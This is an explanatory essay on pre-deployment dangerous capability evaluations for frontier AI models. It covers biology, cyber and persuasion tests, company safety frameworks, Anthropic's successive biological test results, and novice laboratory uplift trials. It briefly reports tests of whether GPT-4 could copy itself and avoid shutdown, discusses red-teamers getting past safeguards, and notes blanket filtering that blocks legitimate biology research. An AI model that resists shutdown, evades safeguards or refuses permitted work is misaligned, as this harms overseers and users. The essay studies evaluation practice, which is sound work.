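# Dangerous capability evaluations before deployment: how biological, cyber and persuasion tests work, and why they fall behind the models

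## What a dangerous capability evaluation is and what it decides

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could enable severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks or manipulating people on a large scale. It measures what the model can do when someone tries hard to make it, regardless of what it does by default. The companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models run these tests, as do government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Much of the testing happens in the last weeks before a release, as part of a launch review that ends with a decision to release the model, release it with extra protections, or hold it back.

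The practice took shape in 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March of that year, it asked more than fifty outside experts to probe the model. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, and in preliminary experiments found it ineffective at this. Two months later, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Toby Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, made the general case for such tests. It argued that developers need to know both whether a model has the capabilities to cause extreme harm and whether it is inclined to use them. It listed nine capabilities to test for, including cyber offence, persuasion and weapons acquisition, and argued that the results should govern decisions about training and release.

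In March 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, one of the first broad sets of such tests to appear in public. The tests covered four areas: persuasion and deception, cyber security, self-proliferation (whether a model can gather resources and set up copies of itself) and self-reasoning (whether it can reason about its own situation and modify itself). They did not cover biological weapons. The researchers found no strong dangerous capabilities in the Gemini 1.0 models but flagged early warning signs. The models were most capable at persuasion and deception, and their abilities in the other areas were rudimentary.

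### From a threat scenario to a decision

A dangerous capability evaluation starts with a threat scenario, which describes who wants to do harm, how they would do it, and what stops them today. Without one, evaluators cannot translate test results into estimates of risk, according to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* by the AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute). The scenarios vary a lot in quality. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compares how twelve developers describe the attackers they worry about. Magic, a company that builds coding models, describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and a million dollars of computing. Others write only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and some describe no attacker at all. These details affect how the test should be designed, because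 whether a model should get five attempts at a task or a hundred depends on how much time and money the attacker has.

The developer uses the scenario to set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it says it will add safeguards or hold a model back. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which is meaningful help to a "novice" (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) in creating a known threat. OpenAI measures the help against the tools available in 2021. The fixed date matters because if the comparison were with last year's model, each new model might add only a little, and many small gains could add up to meaningful help without any one model reaching the threshold.

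Testers can't check a dangerous capability directly, since having someone make a pathogen would itself be dangerous. They need tasks that stand in for the capability, and an argument that the stand-ins are good ones. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large developers, describes three kinds of argument. The one that takes the least work is a comparison with an older model. If a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than one the developer has already judged safe enough to release, the new one should be safe enough too. This works only if the earlier judgement was sound. A more direct approach is to test for a bottleneck. If experts believe that novices are held back by a lack of laboratory skill, testers check whether the model can supply it, and the conclusion depends on the experts having picked the right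 obstacle. The approach that takes the most work is to simulate a large part of the scenario, with novices working through a safe version of the steps, some with the model and some without. This doesn't depend on a theory about bottlenecks, but it requires enough participants to detect an effect.

Evaluators then try to get the model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training, a step called elicitation. The resulting score means little without a baseline for comparison. The baseline can come from other models or from people doing the same tasks, either experts or non-experts depending on the scenario.

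Ideally, the developer would decide in advance which score counts as crossing the threshold. The AI Security Institute described this as a goal it was still working towards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed it. People therefore have to judge what a score means before they make the decision, and that judgement is often contestable.

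The decision can also cover more than one model. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (reported in Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

### Automated tests, red-teaming and uplift trials

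Evaluators have three main instruments, and the more informative ones are slower.

Automated tests are sets of questions or tasks that a computer can administer and mostly grade. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Zhang describes, has 322 questions written by PhD-level virologists about practical laboratory know-how. Cyber security tests usually use capture-the-flag tasks, self-contained exercises in which the model must find a hidden string in a computer system. A second model usually grades open-ended answers, using a rubric from experts. The AI Security Institute says the tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including quality checks and the write-up. Evaluators can therefore cover many areas and repeat the whole set on the next model. But the tests are not very realistic, because a person misusing a model would go back and forth with it over days, follow up on bad answers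 and bring problems that no question-writer thought of. The institute advises against making strong claims from automated results alone.

In expert red-teaming, specialists use the model as an adversary would. They may work through fixed steps of a scenario, or start from a broad goal (the institute's example is "make a lot of money") and see how far the model gets. This can reveal abilities that nobody had listed in advance. A limited exercise takes one or two weeks, and a full one takes several. Red-teaming has narrower coverage, though, and evaluators usually try each scenario only once. The results also depend on which experts take part and what resources they have.

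An uplift trial compares people who have the model with a control group who do not. Uplift is how much better people do with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have, such as a search engine. Of the three instruments, this comes closest to answering the question in the threat scenario. In a March 2026 trial that Zhang cites, run by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley, novices with access to several frontier models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with ordinary internet search. That is a large effect, but knowledge tasks are not the same as laboratory work. The results of every uplift trial depend on which tasks and participants are chosen and how many hours participants get, and Zhang reports that decision-makers often use the results without a clear idea of where they stop applying. Trials also take weeks,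 need careful design and have to use tasks that are harmless in themselves, so nobody can run one for every capability of concern.

The AI Security Institute works in tiers. It runs automated tests first and does the slower work only if a result is concerning or surprising. This is a sensible use of scarce expert time, but if an automated test result is wrongly low, nobody orders the trial that would have corrected it. The institute lists this as an open question.

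### Capabilities and safeguards

Evaluators need separate tests for whether a model can do something dangerous and whether users can get it to do so. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and access limits that stop users from using a capability the model has. Refusals lower the score on a capability test even when the model could do the task, so testers try to work around the safeguards or use a version of the model without safety training. In a safeguard test, red-teamers assume the model has the capability and try to get past the safeguards.

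The two kinds of result also stay valid for different lengths of time. Once a model has shown an ability, the finding stands, but a filter that worked in June may fail in July because somebody has found a new way past it. Anthropic similarly says in its scaling policy that it expects its protections to hold but does not guarantee this against "continually adaptive attackers".

A developer can justify releasing a model with a dangerous capability if the model stays on the developer's servers and has strong safeguards, which the developer can tighten later. This approach doesn't work for an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, because anyone who downloads it can train the refusals away and the developer cannot recall it. The release decision then depends almost entirely on the capability test.

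### Why a failure proves less than a success

Completing a task shows that a model has the ability to do it, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the test was poor. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) therefore says that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

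Chance is one reason a failed test doesn't prove that a model lacks a capability. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, independently, and fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the probability of ten failures is (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.26. Ten failures therefore can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a model that succeeds about one time in four. To bring the bound below 1%, the tester would need 299 runs without a success. Lower success rates also matter if an attacker can try many times. A model that succeeds one time in fifteen will fail all ten runs about half the time, but an attacker who makes a hundred attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once.

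This calculation is optimistic because it allows only for bad luck. If the prompt was clumsy or the model lacked a tool it needed, all ten runs share the defect, and more runs won't reveal it. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from cyber security. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the vulnerabilities of one common type. The Naptime project then gave the same model better surrounding software, and the figure rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. An evaluator who had stopped at the first result would have reported it accurately but greatly underestimated what the model could do.

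This undermines tests for misuse less than it might seem. Barnett and Thiergart concede that an evaluator worried about human attackers only needs to get more out of the model than the attackers could, not find its ceiling, though they think it extremely likely that current tests fall short even of this standard. Evaluators can have advantages over attackers, such as a version of the model without safety training and the means to train it further on the dangerous task. If a skilled team with those advantages spends weeks failing, that is decent evidence that a lone novice would fail too. It is much weaker evidence about a state intelligence service, and evaluators lose these advantages if somebody steals the model's parameters. Solving an exercise also doesn't prove that the model could do the same against a real target.

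This asymmetry explains why developers now often say they "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold. As models improve, developers run out of tests that the models still fail, and so lose their evidence that a model is below a threshold. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that the model did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective assessment than the company would like. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not "rule out" its most serious cyber threshold for a coming model, Astra. This is a weaker claim than saying that a model has crossed the threshold, and how a developer should respond to it is a matter of policy.

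### How company frameworks tie tests to decisions

Developers set out that policy in public documents, usually called frontier safety frameworks. METR, a non-profit that grew out of the team that tested GPT-4 for self-copying, counted twelve companies with such a framework in December 2025. Nine of them set capability thresholds, and a slightly different nine stated conditions under which they would stop a planned release. The frameworks share a structure of if-then commitments. If a model reaches a threshold in testing, the developer must put particular protections in place.

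OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the plainest example. It sets two thresholds for each of three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cyber security, and AI self-improvement. A model at "High" could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI commits not to deploy it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model at "Critical" could open an unprecedented route to severe harm, so safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. The framework doesn't specify which safeguards would be sufficient at Critical, as the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out, and it gives no details of the tests.

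Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in version 3.1 of April, puts more steps between the test and the threshold. Google runs "early warning evaluations" and sets alert thresholds that a model should cross before it reaches a "critical capability level". An alert leads to closer analysis and a response plan. If a model has reached a critical level for misuse, an internal governance body must accept a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before external release. The framework leaves Google considerable discretion. Google may move the alert threshold if it concludes after an alert that the model is still far from the critical level. When judging the remaining risk, it may also consider what other companies' models already offer, so a weakly protected rival model makes a release easier to justify.

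Anthropic has loosened the link between test and launch the most. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's first policy committed it to pause if adequate protections were not ready. Anthropic replaced that approach in February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect in July and was still current on 2 December, when the company updated its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). It has four thresholds: helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, substituting for rare experts in making new ones, AI systems in sensitive positions that could carry out sabotage, and automated research. For each, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The main document is now a Risk Report, which comes out every three to six months and covers all publicly deployed models together. Anthropic adds a further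 analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and an oversight trust must also approve when the case relies heavily on the risk that competitors pose anyway.

The three companies disagree on which capabilities need a threshold. All of them have one for biological weapons. OpenAI and Google also have one for cyber attacks, but Anthropic does not. Only Google has one for manipulation, and it labels that threshold exploratory. OpenAI decided in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to handle persuasion outside the framework, through its rules for model behaviour and use.

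It is also hard to predict from these documents what a company will do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework. Nuclear power's standards are demanding for a field this young, and the scores measure written commitments, not conduct. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so immature science does not fully explain the low scores. The recurring weakness was that companies left themselves discretion over the most important steps, including a pause in development, by using phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", often without saying who makes the final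 decision.

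## Biological tests at Anthropic, from Claude Opus 4 to Mythos 5.1

Anthropic has repeated several of its biological tests on successive models and published the results in system cards, the reports that developers release with their models, so readers can see how the tests become outdated. The company was also early to run an uplift trial with people. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers as of July 2025 and reports that none of the other six, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had run one.

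### The planning trial for Claude Opus 4

The trial was part of the launch review for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's policy at the time sorted protections into AI Safety Levels. A model needed the third level, ASL-3, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a biological or other mass-casualty weapon. It needed ASL-4 if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme.

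Anthropic asked groups of eight to ten people to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and gave them up to two days. The control group had only basic internet resources, which Anthropic chose as the baseline because the internet is the easiest alternative to the model. The other groups could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. Two outside firms supplied the participants, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

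People with Opus 4 scored 63% on average (± 13 points), and the control group scored 25% (± 13), an uplift of 2.53 times. The group with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic tested alongside it, scored 42%, or 1.70 times the control score. Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

Anthropic had concluded from its threat analysis that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was within the acceptable range, but the company decided it was too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3. It also had other reasons for doubt. Deloitte's biosecurity staff spent three days red-teaming the model and noted substantially increased risk in parts of the acquisition pathway, although the model still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Opus 4 also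 scored 0.83 on one of two long virology exercises, and Anthropic treated any score above 0.80 as a sign that a model had reached the threshold.

Caution was reasonable, because a trial of this size can't distinguish 2.53 from 2.8. If the ± 13 points are the standard deviation among individuals and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from roughly 1.7 to 3.6. The interval is wider if they describe the uncertainty in the group averages instead.

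No model could have reached the upper line. The control group scored 25%, so even a group that wrote perfect plans would have scored only four times as much. Anthropic also expressed the line as a raw gain of 0.8, but if that means the difference between the two scores, the largest possible gain was 0.75. The trial could therefore clear a model or place it between the two lines, but it could not show that a model was above the upper one.

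Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. ASL-3 meant filters for weapons-related requests and stronger security against theft of the model's parameters. Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 could enable a novice to build a working weapon, but it applied the protections because it could not rule that out. This is the right approach if missing a real danger could kill a great many people and a false alarm would only block some queries.

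### Expert trials and a very narrow miss

For the higher threshold, Anthropic ran a different trial, in which PhD-level participants had to write a detailed laboratory protocol for a difficult piece of virology. Deloitte designed the trial and a rubric with 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would probably make the protocol useless. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, participants using that model scored 1.97 times as high as their control group. The figure for Opus 4 was 1.82, which differs from the 2.53 above because the participants and task were different. Anthropic had specified in advance that an uplift of more than 2 times, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, would be an important signal.

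The group using Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as its control group, just below the threshold of 2. It averaged 0.668, so the control group averaged about 0.339. Reaching the threshold would have taken an average of 0.678, one percentage point higher. Ten people used Opus 4.5 and eleven were in the control group, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. If one of the ten had scored about ten points higher, or one of the eleven about six points lower, the ratio would have reached 2.

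If individual scores varied about as much as in the planning trial, the 95% interval around the ratio of 1.97 would run from about 1.5 to 2.5. The trial therefore can't show that Opus 4.5 was below the line, or even that it was more helpful than Opus 4. Estimating the ratio to within 0.1 would take around 275 people in each group, and a company is very unlikely to recruit that many biologists with doctorates for every launch.

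The ratio, and therefore any threshold stated as a ratio, also depends heavily on how well the control group does. The Opus 4 groups had two days for the task and the Opus 4.5 groups had four, and the control group with more time did better. Anthropic compared each model with its own control group. Dividing the Opus 4.5 score by the older control score would have given a ratio of about 2.4, but that comparison would have been unfair because the older control group had half as much time.

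The near miss had little effect on Anthropic's decision, because the company treats such cutoffs as reference points for its leaders' judgement. It called these ones highly conservative and noted that the ability to write a protocol may correlate poorly with the ability to carry it out. It concluded that Opus 4.5 was below the higher threshold, but said this was "less clear" than it would like. Much of its doubt came from its limited knowledge of how state weapons programmes work, rather than from sample size. That was partly because it lacked access to restricted information, and it meant the company couldn't say with confidence what kind of help would matter to those programmes.

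The results for the next two models make the trial harder still to read.

| Model | Time window | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.8 (5.6 in the later card) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 days | 4.3 |

People using Opus 4.6 had more critical failures than people using Opus 4.5. The model probably hadn't become worse at virology, since it scored slightly higher than Opus 4.5 on a written virology test. The shorter window may explain part of the difference, and with ten people per group the rest could easily be chance. Chance may also explain part of the improvement between other models. In the same trial, Anthropic had Mythos Preview do the task five times with tools and no human partner. Those runs averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the biologists using the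 model, which suggests that the biologists added little.

Mythos Preview's result, an average of 4.3 critical failures, would have fallen below the cutoff of 4.5 that Anthropic registered for Opus 4.5. By April 2026, however, Anthropic counted a result as notable only if the group averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, which is 10% of the total instead of 25%. It had also stopped using the trial as evidence about the higher threshold and reclassified it as a test concerning known weapons. There is a good argument for both changes. The task follows a published procedure, so doing it well is weak evidence of an ability to invent something new, and Anthropic had warned in November that it might revise the cutoff. Still, setting a cutoff in advance prevents anyone from fitting it to the result, and a developer that changes it between models loses that assurance even when its reasons are sound.

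### How the question-based tests saturated

Written tests don't require recruiting a dozen biologists for two days, but they become less informative as models improve. The best-known one in biology is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory know-how. Anthropic uses its hardest format, in which each question combines text with an image and lists several statements. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Expert virologists average 22.1% on this format.

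Anthropic set its threshold for concern on the Virology Capabilities Test at the experts' average score. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already passed it before Opus 4 was released, so in May 2025 Anthropic called the test saturated, meaning that it could no longer show that a model was below expert level. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used the word for tests on which models were nearing perfect scores. Its *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that this was true of most public multiple-choice tests in biology, but named the Virology Capabilities Test as an exception. Models still got many of its questions wrong, so it could still track improvement.

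The test tracked improvement for about another year. Opus 4.1 scored 43%, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both scored 48%, and Mythos Preview reached 57% in April 2026. Since then the scores have bunched together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, gives 58% for Mythos 5.1, 59% for Mythos 5 and 55% for Opus 5 on an updated version of the test. On the old version Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 scored 56%, so the ranking of those two models depends on the version. If the test has 322 questions and we treat them as a sample of all the questions one might ask, a score of 58% has a margin of error of about five points. The recent scores differ by less than that, so the differences don't mean much, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they do.

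The other automated tests for known weapons have proved no more useful. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on the first of the two long virology exercises, where Opus 4's best of five attempts scored 0.83, and 0.87 on the second. Both of its scores are above the 0.80 threshold and leave little room to measure further improvement. A third test checks whether a model could get harmful genetic material past the screening that DNA manufacturers run on orders. In May 2025 Anthropic's threshold was full success on one pathogen, against several screening methods. In September 2026 even the "low concern" threshold required success on all ten pathogens, with at least one method. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for one of the ten. Anthropic plans to retire the test because it doubts that a good score means the design would work in reality.

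Outscoring virologists on a written test does not show that a model has all of a virologist's skills. Anthropic has said that it doesn't know how much hands-on skill matters compared with theory. Most of the experts it surveyed thought practical know-how was important, though some thought others exaggerated its importance. Laboratory trials with novices address this question directly. Written tests can no longer provide reassurance about biological risk, so Anthropic's conclusions now depend mostly on human judgement.

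### The two current thresholds

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy and replaced the old biological thresholds with CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers models that can help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and it is close to the old ASL-3 test.

CB-2 is the threshold for novel weapons. Under its April 2026 wording, a model crossed it if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic conceded at the time that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already did this, because they make people more productive in general. It said it meant a much larger step, comparable to continuous access to a world-leading expert, and would probably revise the text. By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed an updated threshold for novel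 weapons.

Under the current wording, a model has CB-2 capabilities if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that now limits the development of novel weapons. Speeding up experts is no longer enough; a well-resourced team must be able to use the model to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

The change of wording matters for at least one model, Mythos 5. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that it had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In the same passage Anthropic said that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That sounds a lot like a model that has crossed the threshold as worded in April, though not as worded now. I think the current wording is better, since a threshold that most good models cross can't guide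 anyone. But it also sets a higher bar, and Anthropic adopted it while its models were approaching the lower one.

### How Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone and blocks risky work in biology and cyber security, while Mythos has looser restrictions and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model crosses the CB-1 threshold, and treated it as though it does. The answer now makes little practical difference because the protections for CB-1 are already in place: real-time filters, vetting of users who want exemptions from them, rewards for people who report ways around them, and security against theft. Anthropic rates the remaining catastrophic risk as low but not negligible.

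Anthropic decided that the model falls short of CB-2. Its main evidence is the opinion of experts who tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and then rated that help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could offer). No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time, and those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the new model equal or worse. Two chemistry experts thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0.

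The testers' complaints were fairly consistent. The model rarely proposed new ideas and kept returning to the same design however they prompted it. It built on weak questions without challenging them, and it reassured users about practical obstacles until they pushed back. It almost never invented a citation, but it sometimes misreported what a real paper had found. Catching and correcting such errors took expertise, and people without it carried them forward. These findings are better evidence than any single score of whether a model meets a threshold about replacing experts.

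Other results in the same card point the other way. In one exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to plan the defence of a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The plant disease teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the plant disease teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the firm that ran the exercise that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, which is uncomfortably close to what CB-2 describes. However, the plant disease specialists may have been well short of world-leading, and only five teams took part.

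Mythos 5.1 also scored highly on both automated tests for CB-2. One required it to predict how well genetic sequences would perform and then design better ones. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, had given the same exercise to 57 highly skilled people. Anthropic's first benchmark was an average score above three quarters of those people, and its second was an average above the best of them. Anthropic reports that the model passed the first, and that its predictions beat at least 90% of the participants. The model also passed the other test's only benchmark. Anthropic considers the skills tested necessary but not sufficient for designing novel agents. Scores this high do little to show that the model is below CB-2, so the argument that it is rests on the human testers.

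### How much the evidence can carry

The verdict is probably right, but the evidence for it is thin because the panel had only three chemistry experts. In April, Anthropic said it would treat top ratings from a third of its experts, and at least three, as a meaningful sign of CB-2 capability. If a third of all suitable chemists would give a model the top rating, a random panel of three would still include none of them about 30% of the time. The panel would need eight experts to bring that chance below 5%.

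The tests may also have understated the model's abilities. The testers mostly used an earlier version without safety training, and Anthropic suspects that its weaknesses were somewhat worse than those of the released version, which it says modestly lowers its confidence. Better prompts and tools removed some of the problems, but the lack of new ideas persisted. In the first round of the sequence-design test, the model had two hours of tool use and a budget of a million tokens, the units of text that it reads and writes. In the second, it had 24 hours, twice the token budget and eight graded reports from earlier attempts by another model, and it improved on every measure. Anthropic changed several things at once, so the effect of extra time alone is unclear, but the improvement suggests that the first round hadn't reached the model's limit.

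The September card also contains no results from a trial with a control group. Every team in the crop exercise had the model, and the evidence that it helped is the opinion of seven of the nine participants, who thought the task impossible without it but could be wrong. Anthropic says it may leave out uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, which makes sense when a trial takes weeks and a new model arrives every couple of months. But the record then no longer includes the most informative kind of test, just as the verdicts have become harder to reach.

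Independent scrutiny would help, but biology has had less of it than other risks. For its verdict on automated AI research, Anthropic could cite testing by METR that was consistent with its own. Outside firms ran or graded several of the biological tests, but Anthropic reports no outside judgement on whether the results together support the CB-2 verdict. An outside assessor could make that judgement without repeating the experiments if they could see the unpublished results and ask questions about them.

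Anthropic has taken precautions before reaching a verdict that required them, as it did with Opus 4. It restricted the use of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 for advanced biological research that could be used to cause harm, although it had placed neither model over CB-2. When it launched Fable 5, it diverted almost all biology queries to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) explained that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, and that narrower filters would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The August update cut the number of diverted biology queries by about 85%, but requests in areas such as virology and toxicology still went to the weaker model. These safeguards make a mistaken verdict on CB-2 less dangerous as long as they work. They also limit legitimate researchers' access, so an overcautious verdict has drawbacks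 too.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next upgrade on 9 November 2026, with the same split between general and vetted access. The human tests were larger than before, with 16 participants in each of two scenarios. Mowshowitz's newsletter review of the system card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), quotes the main results. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic again found pervasive failures of judgement and decided, as before, that the model was below CB-2.

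Mowshowitz agreed with that decision but doubted that the method would catch a dangerous model in time, because each model does a little better than the last, each verdict is the same, and at some point somebody will find a way around the weaknesses that the verdicts depend on. Mowshowitz also wanted to know what higher scores would have changed Anthropic's decision. In April the company had published a threshold for its expert ratings, which was a third of experts giving the top mark. Its September account of the ratings for Mythos 5.1 includes the scale and the scores but no threshold.

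## Trials with novices: does AI help people do the laboratory work?

The trials behind Anthropic's launch decisions graded what people wrote, but a good protocol is of little use to someone who can't carry it out. Most earlier trials also graded only written work. In January 2024 OpenAI published one with 100 participants, 50 of them biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. They answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and graders scored the answers out of ten. GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) classes this as mild uplift at most, and not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

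By the end of 2025, the measured gains on written tasks were much larger. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which non-experts wrote protocols for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The success rates would differ by less than the odds. If a fifth of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean that a little over half of the AI group had. AISI also found that the best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts on questions about fixing failed experiments.

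None of this shows that a novice can do the laboratory work. AISI reports that in its internal studies novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But it gives no success rates or control group for that finding, and novices who were making progress may have used the model more because they had more to ask.

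### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology, ran a much larger laboratory trial in the summer of 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked through 39 four-hour sessions. Earlier public studies of hands-on work had ten participants or fewer, or lasted only a short time. After giving everyone four hours of training in using language models, Active Site randomly assigned 76 people to a control group with ordinary internet access and 77 to a group that also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

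The participants attempted five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The first was learning to measure tiny volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus, and the fifth was measuring RNA. They got a goal and a stocked laboratory, but no protocol and no instruction except in safety. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

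Active Site's preregistered main outcome was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Five people in the internet group and four in the AI group did so. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also gives the success rate for each task.

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
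| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in keeping cells alive, though it fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant, with 80% of the AI group succeeding against 63% of the other group. This subgroup result deserves some caution because Hong and colleagues tested several outcomes without adjusting for their number. They also split the later tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

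The researchers combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task of this kind was 1.42 times as high with AI, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is probably the best single estimate from the trial. But they turned to this analysis because so few people had finished the core tasks, so it carries less weight than one registered beforehand.

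### What the null result rules out

For the main outcome, the AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the group without AI, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or more than doubling it. Three more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 1.38.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A new trial would need roughly 250 to 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

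The AI group's low success rate is a firmer finding than the comparison between the groups. Four successes among 77 people imply a true rate between about 2% and 13% for novices like these, with these models and this much time. Most specialists expected a much higher rate. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with a strong forecasting record, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. The median forecast for the AI group was 27%, and the median among virologists was 40%. When 65 of them answered again after seeing the results, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That change is modest given how surprising the results were, but it seems reasonable because much of the risk depends on things other than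 a novice's laboratory skill.

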